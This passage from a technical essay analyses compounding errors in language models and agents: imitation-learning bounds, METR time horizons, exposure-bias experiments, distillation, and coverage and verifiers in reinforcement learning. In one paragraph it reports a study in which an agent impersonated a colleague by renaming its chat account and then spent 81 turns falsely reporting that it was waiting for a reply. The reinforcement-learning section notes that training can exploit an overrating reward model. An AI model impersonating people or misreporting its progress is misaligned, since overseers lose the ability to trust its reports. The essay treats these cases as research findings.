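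Greedy decoding can lower accuracy when the expert is stochastic. Suppose an expert answers ten yes-or-no questions and is right with probability 0.9 on four of them and 0.45 on the other six. A model that copies the expert perfectly and samples its answers gets 63% right on average, like the expert. With greedy decoding, the same model always gets the first four right and the other six wrong, so it scores 40%. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, greedy decoding raised accuracy because the correct answer was usually the most common one.

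### What the writer knew

Demonstrations often depend on information that the text doesn't contain. Suppose that in a company's chat transcripts, employees tell customers where to collect their parcels after looking up the location on a screen that isn't part of the transcript. Half the parcels are at depot A and half at depot B, and the employees are always right.

A model that learns these transcripts perfectly names each depot half the time, as the employees do. Its distribution over replies is identical to theirs, so every distance between the two distributions is zero, but it still sends half the customers to the wrong depot. The regret is 0.5 if the reward depends on where the parcel is, and zero if the reward depends only on the text, which is the only kind of reward the theory covers.

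The model will also be confident about its guess. In the transcripts, whenever an employee has written "depot A", the parcel is at depot A. After writing the same words, the model continues as though they were true and perhaps adds the depot's opening hours. It treats its own guess as evidence about the parcel. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls such errors auto-suggestive delusions and argues that a model should treat its own actions as interventions, which give it no evidence about the causes that would have led an expert to act that way. By that reasoning, the probability that the parcel is at depot A is still one half after the model has written "depot A".

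Now suppose the customer goes to the depot and reports back. The employees' customers always found their parcels, but half of the model's customers write that the parcel isn't there. The total variation distance between the two sets of conversations is then 0.5, but the bound Hε is zero because the model's next-token error on the transcripts was zero. The proof fails because it assumes that the customer's reply depends only on the conversation so far. The reply also depends on where the parcel is, which can be inferred from what the employees wrote but not from what the model wrote.

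Hidden information thus makes the bound too optimistic, and more transcripts of the same kind don't help. Recording what was on the screen or giving the model access to it would solve the problem. Advice from someone who can see the screen helps little with the first reply, as with the simulated robots that saw less than their expert. An annotator who sees only what the model sees would instead write that someone needs to look up the location.

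Much human writing has this structure, since authors report measurements, private conversations and documents that they don't reproduce. Confident errors alone don't confirm the explanation, because a model that has learned a fact badly also makes them. A better test would compare models trained on the same demonstrations with and without the missing information.

### What counts as one step?

The horizon H can count tokens, reasoning steps or tool calls. A reply of 10,000 tokens might consist of 100 reasoning steps of 100 tokens each. If the average total variation distance is 0.000001 per token, it is at most 0.0001 per step. The bound Hε on the distance over the whole reply is 0.01 whether H counts tokens or steps. Under dense reward, the bound εH² is 100 points out of 10,000 if each token is worth one point, and 1 out of 100 if each step is, which is 1% either way. The log-loss bound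 treats the whole trajectory as one data point, so it doesn't depend on how the reply is divided.

The unit matters more for bounds that use recoverability. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens while making 50 tool calls, and a single wrong call can delete the user's files and lose the whole reward of one point. Then μ is 1 whether we count tokens or calls. If the agent makes an error at 0.01% of its tokens, the bound μHε is 1, which guarantees nothing. But the agent may correct most errors in a command before sending it. If it sends a wrong command in only 0.2% of calls, the bound is 50 × 0.002, or 0.1. The token-level bound is larger because it treats every token error as if it could lose the whole reward, even if the agent corrects it before sending the command.

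Consistency between units also lets us check a recent claim about distillation. If the total variation distance between a teacher's and a student's next-step distributions is at most ε at each reasoning step, averaged over prefixes the teacher wrote, then the distance over the whole trajectory of L steps is at most Lε. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Backtracking When It Strays*, but state that the distance over the whole trajectory grows in the worst case with the square of L.

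Their proof starts from a correct inequality, which adds up the distances at the individual steps over prefixes the *student* wrote:

$$\text{TV}\left(P_{\text{teacher}},P_{\text{student}}\right)\;\le\;\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}\left[\text{TV}_l\right]$$

Here $\text{TV}_l$ is the distance between the two next-step distributions at step $l$. After an early mistake, the student may reach prefixes the teacher would never write, where $\text{TV}_l$ can be as large as 1. The sum on the right can therefore grow quadratically, up to εL(L+1)/2. The paper concludes that the left-hand side does too, but this doesn't follow, because an upper bound can grow faster than the quantity it limits. Summing over the teacher's prefixes instead, where the assumption applies directly, gives a bound of Lε, just as it gives Hε for tokens. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, this linear bound is 0.1, while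 the sum over the student's prefixes can reach 5.05, even though a total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

A quadratic upper bound would be true but loose. The appendix's stronger claim, that the distance is at least of order L²ε, contradicts the linear bound once L is large. The claim also depends on how the text is divided into steps. Merging the steps in pairs halves L and at most doubles ε, so Lε doesn't increase but L²ε falls by at least half, even though the two distributions over texts haven't changed. The expected number of steps at which the student acts differently from the teacher can, however, grow quadratically. That number matters when every step earns a reward, as in Ross and Bagnell's result.

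The paper's training method doesn't depend on the quadratic law. The student writes a solution while the method checks each step using the teacher's probabilities. When a step looks too improbable, the method returns to an earlier point that still looked sound and has the teacher continue from there. It then attaches the teacher's continuation to the student's flawed attempt, so that the student learns to correct itself. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3% on reasoning tasks. They also found that as the context grew longer, the student's next-token predictions after its own text differed increasingly from its predictions after the teacher's text. This measurement compares predictions in two different contexts, so it doesn't show how fast the distance between whole trajectories grows.

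## Do the errors of language models grow with the length of their output?

For a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun prepared a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. LeCun argued that if every token has a probability e of spoiling the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

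This is the earlier case in which an answer can earn only one point, given at the end, and any error loses it. With e = 0.001, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, and almost no 10,000-token answers would be.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula and state that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never corrects its errors. Even under these assumptions, the chance of failure grows at most linearly with length. The formula also implies that small gains in accuracy greatly increase the length a model can handle. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length at which half of all attempts succeed rises from 69 steps to 693.

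### Testing the premises

The error rate e may change as replies get longer. Under the assumptions of the length-independent bound for log loss, a model trained on replies ten times as long may have a tenth of the error per token. Within a single reply, however, the error rate may rise as the text gets longer or as mistakes accumulate.

Independence matters because the same average error rate can affect many answers or only a few. Suppose 0.1% of tokens are wrong and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. If the errors are independent, 37% of answers contain none, compared with 99% if all the errors fall in 1% of the answers.

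Errors can also often be reversed, at least in principle. In the earlier example, correcting nine out of ten arithmetic slips reduced the share of wrong answers from 63% to 9.5%. It is less clear whether agents make such corrections in practice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

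The AI model Claude annotated 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median run went wrong after 18% of its length. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No response removed the error. The sample excludes runs in which an agent corrected its mistake and finished the task, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover. Failed runs also tend to be long, as with the 81 turns of waiting, so the original mistake comes at a smaller percentage of the run than it would in one of normal length.

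### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours about a year later, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

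In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

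If failures came at a constant rate per minute of human work, the rise from 59 minutes to 12 hours would mean that the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its earlier value. These models still write one token at a time, so e is not a fixed property of autoregressive models. LeCun's formula could still describe how any one model's success declines with length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed something very close to this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggesting that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, and the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 0.25 times, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

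Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

Here t is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ the 50% horizon. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a k below 1 means the rate declines. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. The value for humans was about 0.37. The table shows the effect of k for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

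| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Declining rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

METR's own curve has a different shape from Hamilton's but fits about as well. The two curves differ so much at high success rates that Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

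A declining rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. The curves are based only on whether each attempt succeeded and how long the task takes a human, so they compare different tasks instead of following an agent through one. If some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, the combined curve shows a declining rate even when the rate is constant within every task. Ord pointed this out in 2025.

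METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this effect is large. The model's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt at a task near the horizon were an independent coin toss, all six would have the same result for only about 3% of tasks. Much of the apparently random failure is therefore a stable difference between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

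Human working time is also an uneven measure of how much an AI model has to do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily at most other lengths. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

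We also can't tell from the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon whether the failure rate is constant. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to the same model, a ratio of 0.2 would become about 0.6, well above the 0.32 that a constant rate predicts. The growth of horizons over time is much more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that doubling times changed by at most 10%, although plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

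### Do models err more after seeing their own errors?

Average scores on tasks of different lengths can't show why models fail at the longer ones. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora et al., 2022) analyzes exposure bias as an imitation learning problem and reports that errors accumulate in generated text without showing up in the usual loss on human text.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it sees one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with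 a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This measure counts only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier mistake doesn't make every later turn wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy also dropped when the history contained errors.

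This is a good test of exposure bias, because the length of the text stays the same and only its correctness changes. But the effect does not explain why most runs of Qwen3-32B contained a mistake within 15 turns. Until a model makes its first mistake, its history contains none, so the time to the first mistake depends only on how well it continues correct text. Exposure bias affects how many mistakes follow, so it matters a lot if each turn is scored separately and not at all if one mistake fails the whole run.

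The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce successful answers rather than likely continuations. They also suggest that the models may rely less on their earlier answers, since their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Asking ordinary models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem, but removing old turns from the history helped.

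Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Under LeCun's premises, GPT-5's result would correspond to an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number. This estimate is rough because a model doesn't have to add the numbers one after another.

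Agents can also fail on long tasks because they trained only on short ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained by cloning completed 100% of four-step tasks, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Even with a correct history, its accuracy after the fourth step was only 69% on the eight-step tasks and 50% on the 16-step ones. If it got the first four steps right and each of the other four independently with probability 0.69, it would complete about 22% of the eight-step tasks. This is close to the 25% observed, so exposure bias can explain little of the failure on those tasks.

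*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, varied only the number of actions a task required, keeping the decision rules the same. Increasing the length alone made training unstable. The study attributes this to the difficulty of finding successful sequences of actions and of working out which actions deserve credit, both problems of learning from reward. Training became more stable when the agent could take several steps as one action or had subgoals to aim for. Models trained this way also coped better with tasks longer than those they had seen in training, unlike the cloned model that had practiced only four-step tasks. The study shows that longer tasks make training harder, but it doesn't measure how often a trained model errs at each step.

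### Training on the student's own outputs

If exposure bias causes many errors, a model should improve when it trains on text that it wrote itself. On-policy distillation, where a teacher scores the student's own replies, reduces the average of

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})}$$

This average is the KL divergence taken over the student's replies instead of the teacher's. In practice, developers usually treat the text before each token as given and weight the token by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the weight is −3.9 and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the weight is +0.69. The weight doesn't reflect any problems the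 token causes later in the reply.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that most of the benefit of on-policy distillation comes from the beginning of the reply. The student was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. Training on only the first 30% of each reply worked about as well as training on all of it, while the student learned almost nothing from training on the last 30%.

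The researchers also let the teacher finish replies that the student had begun, which measures the quantity $J_h$ from the derivation of the recoverability bound. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's. A person could throw away a bad draft and start again, but this teacher often didn't, perhaps because it had rarely seen such text in training. The bounds for DAgger guarantee little when the expert can't recover. For this pair of models, avoiding early mistakes probably matters more than learning to repair them.

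Two studies apply DAgger's idea to agents that fix software bugs and test them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, choose at random before each turn whether the student or the teacher will act. The teacher also records what it would do at every turn, and the student learns to imitate those actions. As training goes on, the student acts more often.

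The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model for programming. The smaller student solved 27.3% of the problems and the larger one 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than with on-policy distillation, the best of the other methods, so the gain over plain cloning was at least as large. A difference of 3.9 points is about 20 problems, which is useful, but repeating the experiment could change it noticeably.

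DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to this method. Li and colleagues train on a new batch in each round instead of all the data so far, and the guarantee requires the loss to be convex in the model's weights, which isn't true of neural networks. But the student still trains on many of the situations it creates.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, let the student work alone for a random number of turns, up to 30, then switch once to the expert, which finishes the run. They keep only runs whose final code passes the tests, and train only on the expert's part. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. Unlike the teacher in the distillation study, the expert in this run could recover after a long series of bad decisions.

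Qwen2.5-Coder students with 7 and 32 billion parameters solved 14% and 13% more problems, in relative terms, when trained with this method than when trained to clone the expert's complete runs. The best models solved 20.8% and 40.0% of the problems, so the improvement was roughly three percentage points for the smaller student and five for the larger.

Lauffer and colleagues state that their method lacks DAgger's guarantee because the training data don't fully match the situations the student encounters. The expert gives no advice on the turns before it takes over, and afterwards its own actions determine what happens. Keeping only successful runs also removes from the data the mistakes that even the expert couldn't repair. The expert's corrections seem essential, since training on runs that the student completed alone, even successful ones, could make the model considerably worse.

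These gains make exposure bias a plausible cause of failure, but they don't show that errors compound with length. Corrections also give the student more varied examples, which might help on short tasks too. A gain that grows with the number of turns would be clearer evidence of compounding, but a single score for the whole benchmark can't show whether that happens.

### A few decisive tokens

LeCun's formula assumes that every token has the same chance of making the answer wrong, but most changes of wording do no harm. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and an error matters at only ten of them. A model that errs at 0.1% of tokens, spread evenly, gets about 1% of its answers wrong. A second model errs half as often, at 0.05% of tokens, but all its errors fall on those ten, where its error rate is 5%. It gets about 40% of its answers wrong.

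Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, use this distinction to explain a puzzling result from training small models on a teacher's text. The teacher's full probabilities contain more information than single tokens sampled from them, but across seven pairs of models, students trained on a mixture of the two did better than students trained on the full probabilities alone. Students trained on the mixture matched the teacher less well on the teacher's own text, but they made up for this by matching it better on text they wrote themselves.

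The paper calls places where the next token has to be exact bridges and places where several tokens would do gardens. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign can ruin a calculation, while replacing "excellent" with "great" rarely matters. To measure how sensitive a place is, imagine forcing one particular token there and letting the teacher write everything else. The sensitivity κ is the resulting increase in the student's imitation error, per visit to that place. Under some conditions on the two models,

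$$\text{exposure bias}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}\left[\sum_a \kappa(a\mid s)\,\left|\Delta(a\mid s)\right|+C\Big(\sum_a\left|\Delta(a\mid s)\right|\Big)^2\right]$$

Here Δ(a | s) is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probability for token a after text s, and C is a constant. Exposure bias is the student's imitation error on its own text minus its imitation error on the teacher's text. A difference in probability contributes more to the first term when κ is larger.

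According to the paper, training on single tokens concentrates the student's probability on the teacher's choice, which helps at bridges, while training on the teacher's full probabilities preserves variety in gardens. A mixture can do both. This explanation depends on limited data or a limited student, because with unlimited data both kinds of training minimize the same loss if the loss is the KL divergence averaged over the teacher. The mixture also did better than several on-policy methods and used about a tenth of the training resources. A developer can therefore reduce exposure bias without training on the student's own text.

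The sensitivity κ resembles recoverability, since in both cases the teacher continues after one forced mistake. But recoverability measures lost reward, while κ measures how badly the student would imitate the teacher afterwards. A token can make the answer wrong without making the rest of the text harder to imitate. In the parcel example, choosing the wrong depot determines the outcome for the customer, but its κ could be close to zero.

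### Quadratic, linear or independent of length?

The exponent k in Hamilton's curve can be roughly compared with the theory. On tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, the chance of failure is about $0.69\,(t/T_{50})^k$, which is independent of length if k is 0, linear if k is 1 and quadratic if k is 2. With the estimates of 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of failure grows with length, but more slowly than linearly. These estimates may partly reflect the mix of easy and hard tasks.

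They also provide little evidence about Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which needs a reward at every step. METR and SWE-bench Verified score only the outcome, so a failed run counts the same whether the agent made one mistake or a hundred. The running-total task is a better test because it also scores each turn. On that task, models without reasoning made more errors after earlier ones, so their total errors can grow faster than linearly, though not necessarily quadratically. Earlier errors had no such effect on the reasoning models, which is consistent with linear growth if length itself doesn't raise their error rate.

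None of these measurements directly tests the length-independent bound for log loss. That bound compares models that are each trained on complete demonstrations of the same length as their tasks, while most of the experiments test one trained model on longer tasks. The closest test is the bracket experiment by Foster and colleagues, where regret grew with length, probably because longer strings were harder to learn. The software studies compare training methods at whatever length each problem requires, so their gains are consistent with any of the three patterns.

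A better experiment would train a separate model for each task length, with the same rules and the same number of demonstrations, and score every step. It would also compare error rates at the same position after the teacher's text and after the model's own text. If the error rate on the model's own text rises in proportion to the position, the total number of errors grows quadratically with length. If the rate is the same at every position and every task length, the total grows linearly. The total can be independent of length only if the rate per step falls as tasks get longer.

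## When does theory favor reinforcement learning over imitation?

DAgger's regret bound is linear in the number of steps because an expert supplies the right action in every state the learner reaches. Reinforcement learning also trains on the learner's own states, but it doesn't get the same bound because it has no expert. The learner gets only a score and has to find out by trial which actions raise it. Bounds for reinforcement learning therefore depend on how likely the learner is to try good replies and on whether the scores are accurate.

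### Regret as a sum of advantages

The performance difference lemma, the identity behind DAgger's bound, makes these conditions visible. In that derivation, the learner began each episode and the expert finished it. For reinforcement learning we swap the roles. Let π° be any policy we would like the learner π̂ to match, and let $K_h$ be the expected return when π° takes the first $h$ actions and the learner takes the rest. Then $K_0$ is the learner's return, $K_H$ is the return of π°, and regret is the sum of the gains in between:

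$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(K_h-K_{h-1}\right)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^\circ}\left[\hat Q_h(s,a)-\hat V_h(s)\right]$$

Here $\hat V_h(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onward if the learner makes all the remaining choices, and $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the next action is $a$. The difference $\hat Q_h(s,a) - \hat V_h(s)$ is called the advantage of $a$.

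Suppose a model opens 10% of its answers to the train question with "From 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour". Answers with this opening are right 90% of the time and the others 40% of the time, so the model is right 45% of the time overall. If we treat the opening as a single action, its advantage is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. A policy that always used this opening and otherwise wrote like the model would be right 90% of the time, so the model's regret relative to that policy is also 0.45.

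We can measure this advantage without an expert by having the model finish several replies from the same opening and having a grader score them. But the sum averages over the states that π° visits, which the model may rarely reach. If the model used the good opening in only one reply in a million, training would almost never reveal the opening's advantage. Coverage is how much probability the starting model gives to good replies. Exploration means deliberately trying replies that the model would otherwise rarely write.

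The scores matter too. Suppose a developer trains a reward model $\hat r$ on graded replies from the base model, and its average error on such replies is $\epsilon_r$. If π° never gives a reply more than C times the probability that the base model gives it, the average error on replies from π° is at most $C\epsilon_r$. A learner that maximizes $\hat r$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C\,\epsilon_r+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\hat r-r\right]$$

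The last term is the amount by which the reward model overrates the learner's own replies, and training can increase it. The horizon H doesn't appear in the bound, but C can depend on it, because C compares the probabilities of whole replies. If π° makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the base model does, the ratio is 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

### What an expert's answers can add

An expert who answers questions can make some of this easier. Foster and colleagues give three examples where such interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In the two-step problem described earlier, learning to repair a mistake was easier than learning to avoid it.

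In another two-step problem, the expert acts at random in a complicated way, but the value of each action is simple to learn. If the expert reports the value of every action in the states the learner reaches, the learner needs only a few episodes to reach zero regret. Without those values, the number of episodes grows with the complexity of the expert's behavior, even under DAgger. Adding the values to recorded demonstrations doesn't help. These lower bounds apply to learners that must choose from a given set of policies.

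The remaining example contains a state that reveals which of two possible experts the learner is learning from. The expert never visits this state, so no demonstration includes it, and DAgger doesn't visit it either. DAgger's regret stays of order H/n after n episodes, while a learner that visits the state on purpose identifies the expert almost at once. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived. The examples also all rely on an expert, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to estimate the values from its own graded replies. It can explore only by writing something unusual and seeing how it scores.

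### How next-token training provides coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how well next-token training prepares a model for learning from reward. Their test case is Best-of-N, where the model writes N replies and a grader picks the best. They measure coverage as

$$\text{Cov}_N=P_{y\sim\text{source}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

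This measure is the share of the source's replies that the model writes at most 1/N as often as the source does. A low value is provably necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to do about as well as the source.

By this measure, model B from the discussion of misspecification is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than model A. Log-loss training selected B, although B got 20% of its replies wrong and A only 0.05%. That is a bad choice for a user who takes the first reply. With a grader and five attempts per prompt, however, B fails on only 0.03% of prompts, because 0.2^5 is 0.00032. A still fails on 0.05%, since it has practically no chance of answering a rare prompt correctly.

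Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes realizability, which this example violates. For a finite set of policies Π, it bounds $\text{Cov}_N$ by a term of order log|Π|/n, with no explicit dependence on length. The Hellinger bound for log-loss cloning already implies a rate of this order, but the theorem also shows that part of the error shrinks as N grows. Each training example that the model fails to cover lowers its log-likelihood by at least log N relative to the source, so a model with many such examples can't have the highest likelihood.

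In a task that required finding paths through graphs, KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage didn't depend on length. During training, coverage sometimes got worse while KL divergence was still improving, so the version of a model with the lowest loss isn't always the best one to continue with. For one class of models, coverage can still worsen with length under plain stochastic gradient descent, but normalizing the gradients removes this dependence.

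A model can have good coverage on average and still miss some replies entirely. Suppose the source gives a certain reply 0.1% of the time. There is a 61% chance that 500 examples don't contain it, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, although $\text{Cov}_N$ is only 0.001. Reinforcement learning that samples from this model will never find the missing reply.

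Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how likely a model must be to produce a reply before reinforcement learning can reinforce it. They rewarded models only for producing a particular movie quote. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially gave the quote a probability of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. More samples might have been enough, since a group of 16 replies would still contain the quote about 8% of the time at 0.5%, so the results don't establish a fixed threshold. Clay and colleagues also report that a model can learn behavior it would almost never produce by chance if the reward gives partial credit for getting closer, for instance based on the number of edits separating the reply from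 the quote.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce coverage. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) measured the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this share fell from 51.2% to 48.3% after reinforcement learning, even though single attempts became more accurate. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 63.3% to 64.2%, but about a fifth of the model's replies before reinforcement learning had hit the length limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that other studies disagree in the same way and proposes a model in which both outcomes are possible. *TailSFT* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to improve coverage before reinforcement learning begins.

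### Why a verifier can need fewer examples

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, grades help more than demonstrations. They compare two ways to fine-tune the same base model. A verifier-free method imitates n correct solutions from an expert, while a verifier-based method learns from n graded replies from the base model. A reply earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution, then one point for every remaining token in a budget of H. Solving a problem sooner earns more, so the total can reach H, as under dense reward.

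The theorem requires the base model's solutions to be heterogeneous, meaning the reward varies widely between replies to the same problem. The rewards must also be anti-concentrated, meaning a fair share of the replies earn well above the average. Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens, and half the replies solve the problem at token 100 and the other half at token 900. The early solutions earn 901 points and the late ones 101, with a mean of 501 and a standard deviation of 400, so both conditions hold.

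Up to logarithmic factors, every verifier-free method then has worst-case regret of at least order H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method has worst-case regret of at most order H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first bound grows as √H and the second stays constant.

The lower bound for imitation extends the one that Foster and colleagues proved for experts who choose at random. Without grades, the learner has no information about which solutions are better, so it has to copy the expert's mixture of solutions. From n demonstrations, it can estimate how often the expert gives fast solutions only to within about 1/√n. In the example, each percentage point of error in this frequency changes the expected reward by 8 points.

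Learning to grade is easier because the correct grade for a given reply is fixed. A single wrong grade is enough to rule out a candidate verifier, so the error falls as 1/n, as it does when cloning a deterministic expert. What remains is to show that the base model covers a policy at least as good as the expert. Setlur and colleagues only consider experts that are close to the base model. For one prompt, let $w$ be the expert's probability for a reply divided by the base model's, and let κ be the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the base model's replies. If $r$ is the reward, $\bar r$ its mean and σ its standard deviation under the base model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

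$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{base})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[(w-1)(r-\bar r)\right]\le\sigma\sqrt{\kappa}$$

With κ = 0.5, no expert in the example can earn more than 501 + 283 = 784 points. A policy that writes only the base model's fast solutions earns 901. It at most doubles the base model's probability of any reply, so the factor C in the earlier bound is 2. In general, if a share c of the base model's replies earn at least σ√κ above the mean, C is at most 1/c, and the regret is at most of order H log|R|/(cn), where |R| is the number of candidate verifiers. To avoid rewarding overrated replies, the method rates each policy by the lowest score it gets from any verifier that fits the data, then chooses the policy with the highest rating.

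The √H gap can be a small fraction of the maximum score. With 1,024 examples and a budget of 1,024 tokens, √H is 32 points, or about 3% of the maximum. If both numbers quadruple, the gap doubles to 64 points but falls to 1.6% of the maximum. In the theorem, an expert's solution and a graded reply each count as one example, although their costs may differ greatly. The theorem doesn't cover a teacher whose replies are very different from the base model's.

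Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on a puzzle in which GPT-2 XL had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. As the token budget grew, a model that imitated correct replies fell further behind the expert. Reinforcement learning with a trained verifier nearly matched the expert except at very large budgets, where the verifier was less accurate. When the base model's replies varied little, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

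They then used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. The imitators learned from traces that joined a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one. The verifier-based method was Best-of-N with a trained verifier, because reinforcement learning with long replies would have taken too much compute. Best-of-N matched the imitators' performance with about an eighth of the tokens, or with about a sixth of the training data. It also did better than S1, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, when both could use the same number of tokens.

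Imitation again performed better on problems where the base model's solutions varied little. This agrees with the theory, but the large average advantage depends partly on the training traces, which varied in length by design. The mathematics experiments are also evidence for using a verifier, and only indirectly for reinforcement learning.

### When the reward signal is strong enough

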